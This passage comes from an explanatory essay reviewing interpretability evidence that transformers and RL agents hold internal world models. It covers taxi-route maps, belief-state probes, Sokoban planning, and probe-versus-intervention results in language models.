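The evidence about navigation looked much worse at first. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan to predict the next turn from the starting point, the destination and the turns so far. The best network made legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its outputs was a tangle. Its performance also fell sharply when they forced three-quarters of its turns away from the destination. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the real map.

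Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the inside of this network and found an almost complete map. For 99.6% of intersections, when the taxi was there, they could tell from the network's activity at least 90% of the time. They then edited the activity to place the taxi at a different intersection, one move from its destination. In a set of 200 tests, the network chose the right move from the new position 93% of the time. It chose that move only 8% of the time when the edit used random intersections, and never without the edit.

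To test whether the map included streets, they inserted the code for an intersection, gave the network a move, and checked which intersection's code grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 76.6% of streets and in the top five for 93.3%. Here the network is predicting the next state from a state and an action, so it has much of the content of a world model in the AI sense.

It doesn't seem to use the map to plan routes, however. Beckmann and colleagues found that one mechanism favours legal turns and another, which they call a goal compass, favours turns towards the destination. Following a compass is much simpler than using the map to compare routes. When the researchers removed the compass, the turns stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant destinations. When they set the compass to a different direction, the taxi followed it.

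The tangled map instead came from overlap between the codes for 4,516 intersections, which share a space with only 1,600 dimensions. When a long ride is still far from its destination, the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, and the code for another intersection can become stronger. The network then makes a turn that would be legal somewhere else. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the share of rides without illegal turns from 91.5% to 97.3%. Reconstructing a model from an imperfect system's behaviour can therefore produce a much worse map than the one inside the system.

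Some of the networks really did have poor maps. Beckmann and colleagues compared three sets of training rides:

| Training rides | Intersections that could be read reliably | Intersections where most position edits worked | Streets whose next intersection a probe could predict | Success when forced off course |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest routes with noise | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
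| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The network in the first row was smaller, but the other two were the same size, so size doesn't explain the difference between them. All three had a working compass. A likely reason for the difference is that random walks include positions and turns that shortest routes never do. Wentworth's and Nayebi's theorems have a similar condition, since they guarantee only the distinctions that some task requires.

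The network also learned something like Conant and Ashby's map first, and something closer to a fuller model later. Early in training, it grouped intersections by their legal turns, which is all that a map from positions to legal turns needs. It later learned to distinguish the intersections within each group. Even in the finished network, intersections with the same legal turns had similar codes, so many mistakes about position were harmless because a turn that was legal at the mistaken intersection was often legal at the actual one.

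### Beliefs and plans

In these board and street experiments, the list of moves determines the current state. Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, studied a case in which the state stays uncertain. Two simple random machines each took the other's output symbols as input, and a transformer learned to predict the symbols. The best possible predictor keeps a posterior probability for each hidden state of the machines. Linear probes of the transformer recovered these posteriors, explaining at least 99.2% of their variation.

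The researchers then replaced the part of the network's activity that encoded its belief about one machine with a belief from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the network's original predictions and those that Bayes' theorem gives for the inserted belief. Half-way edits produced intermediate predictions, which suggests that the network hadn't simply memorised separate cases. But the edits did not work well for every pair of machines tested.

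The transformer kept the two beliefs separate, which takes fewer numbers than combining them. For two machines with three hidden states each, one of which can send two symbols, separate beliefs take 7 numbers, while a joint belief could take 17. These beliefs can be located in the transformer's activity, unlike those an observer attributes to a thermostat. They are close to what Wentworth's theorem requires a memory to store, although the transformer could look back at the symbols and didn't need to save memory in Wentworth's sense. Because the transformer has no actions to compare, the result is evidence that it uses a model of hidden states to predict, but not that it uses one to choose actions.

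The best evidence that networks look ahead when choosing actions comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't undo a bad push. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a network had an internal plan that predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead and affected them. At the start of a level, the network sometimes moved back and forth, which gave it extra time to compute. The plan got longer and better over the first few steps.

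*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a more direct test on another Sokoban agent. The experimenters edited the agent's memory so that it formed a worse plan, and the agent carried out that plan. This comes closest to showing an agent using a world model in the AI sense, since the agent settles on future actions before taking them. But a plan only lists the actions the agent will take. To show that the agent also has a predictor, researchers would have to find where it represents what would happen under the plans it rejects.

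These networks are small, and each learned a narrow task. General-purpose language models are harder to examine, and evidence from probes can disagree with evidence from interventions. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used probes to predict which animal a model would mention in its next sentence. For two models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, the probes scored near 0.6 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers then replaced the activity at the same point in the text, in every layer, with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the probes had found the model's plan, this should have changed the animal, but the results suggested that the information wasn't controlling the choice. One possible explanation, mentioned in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), is that information about later text may be there because it helps with the current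 prediction.
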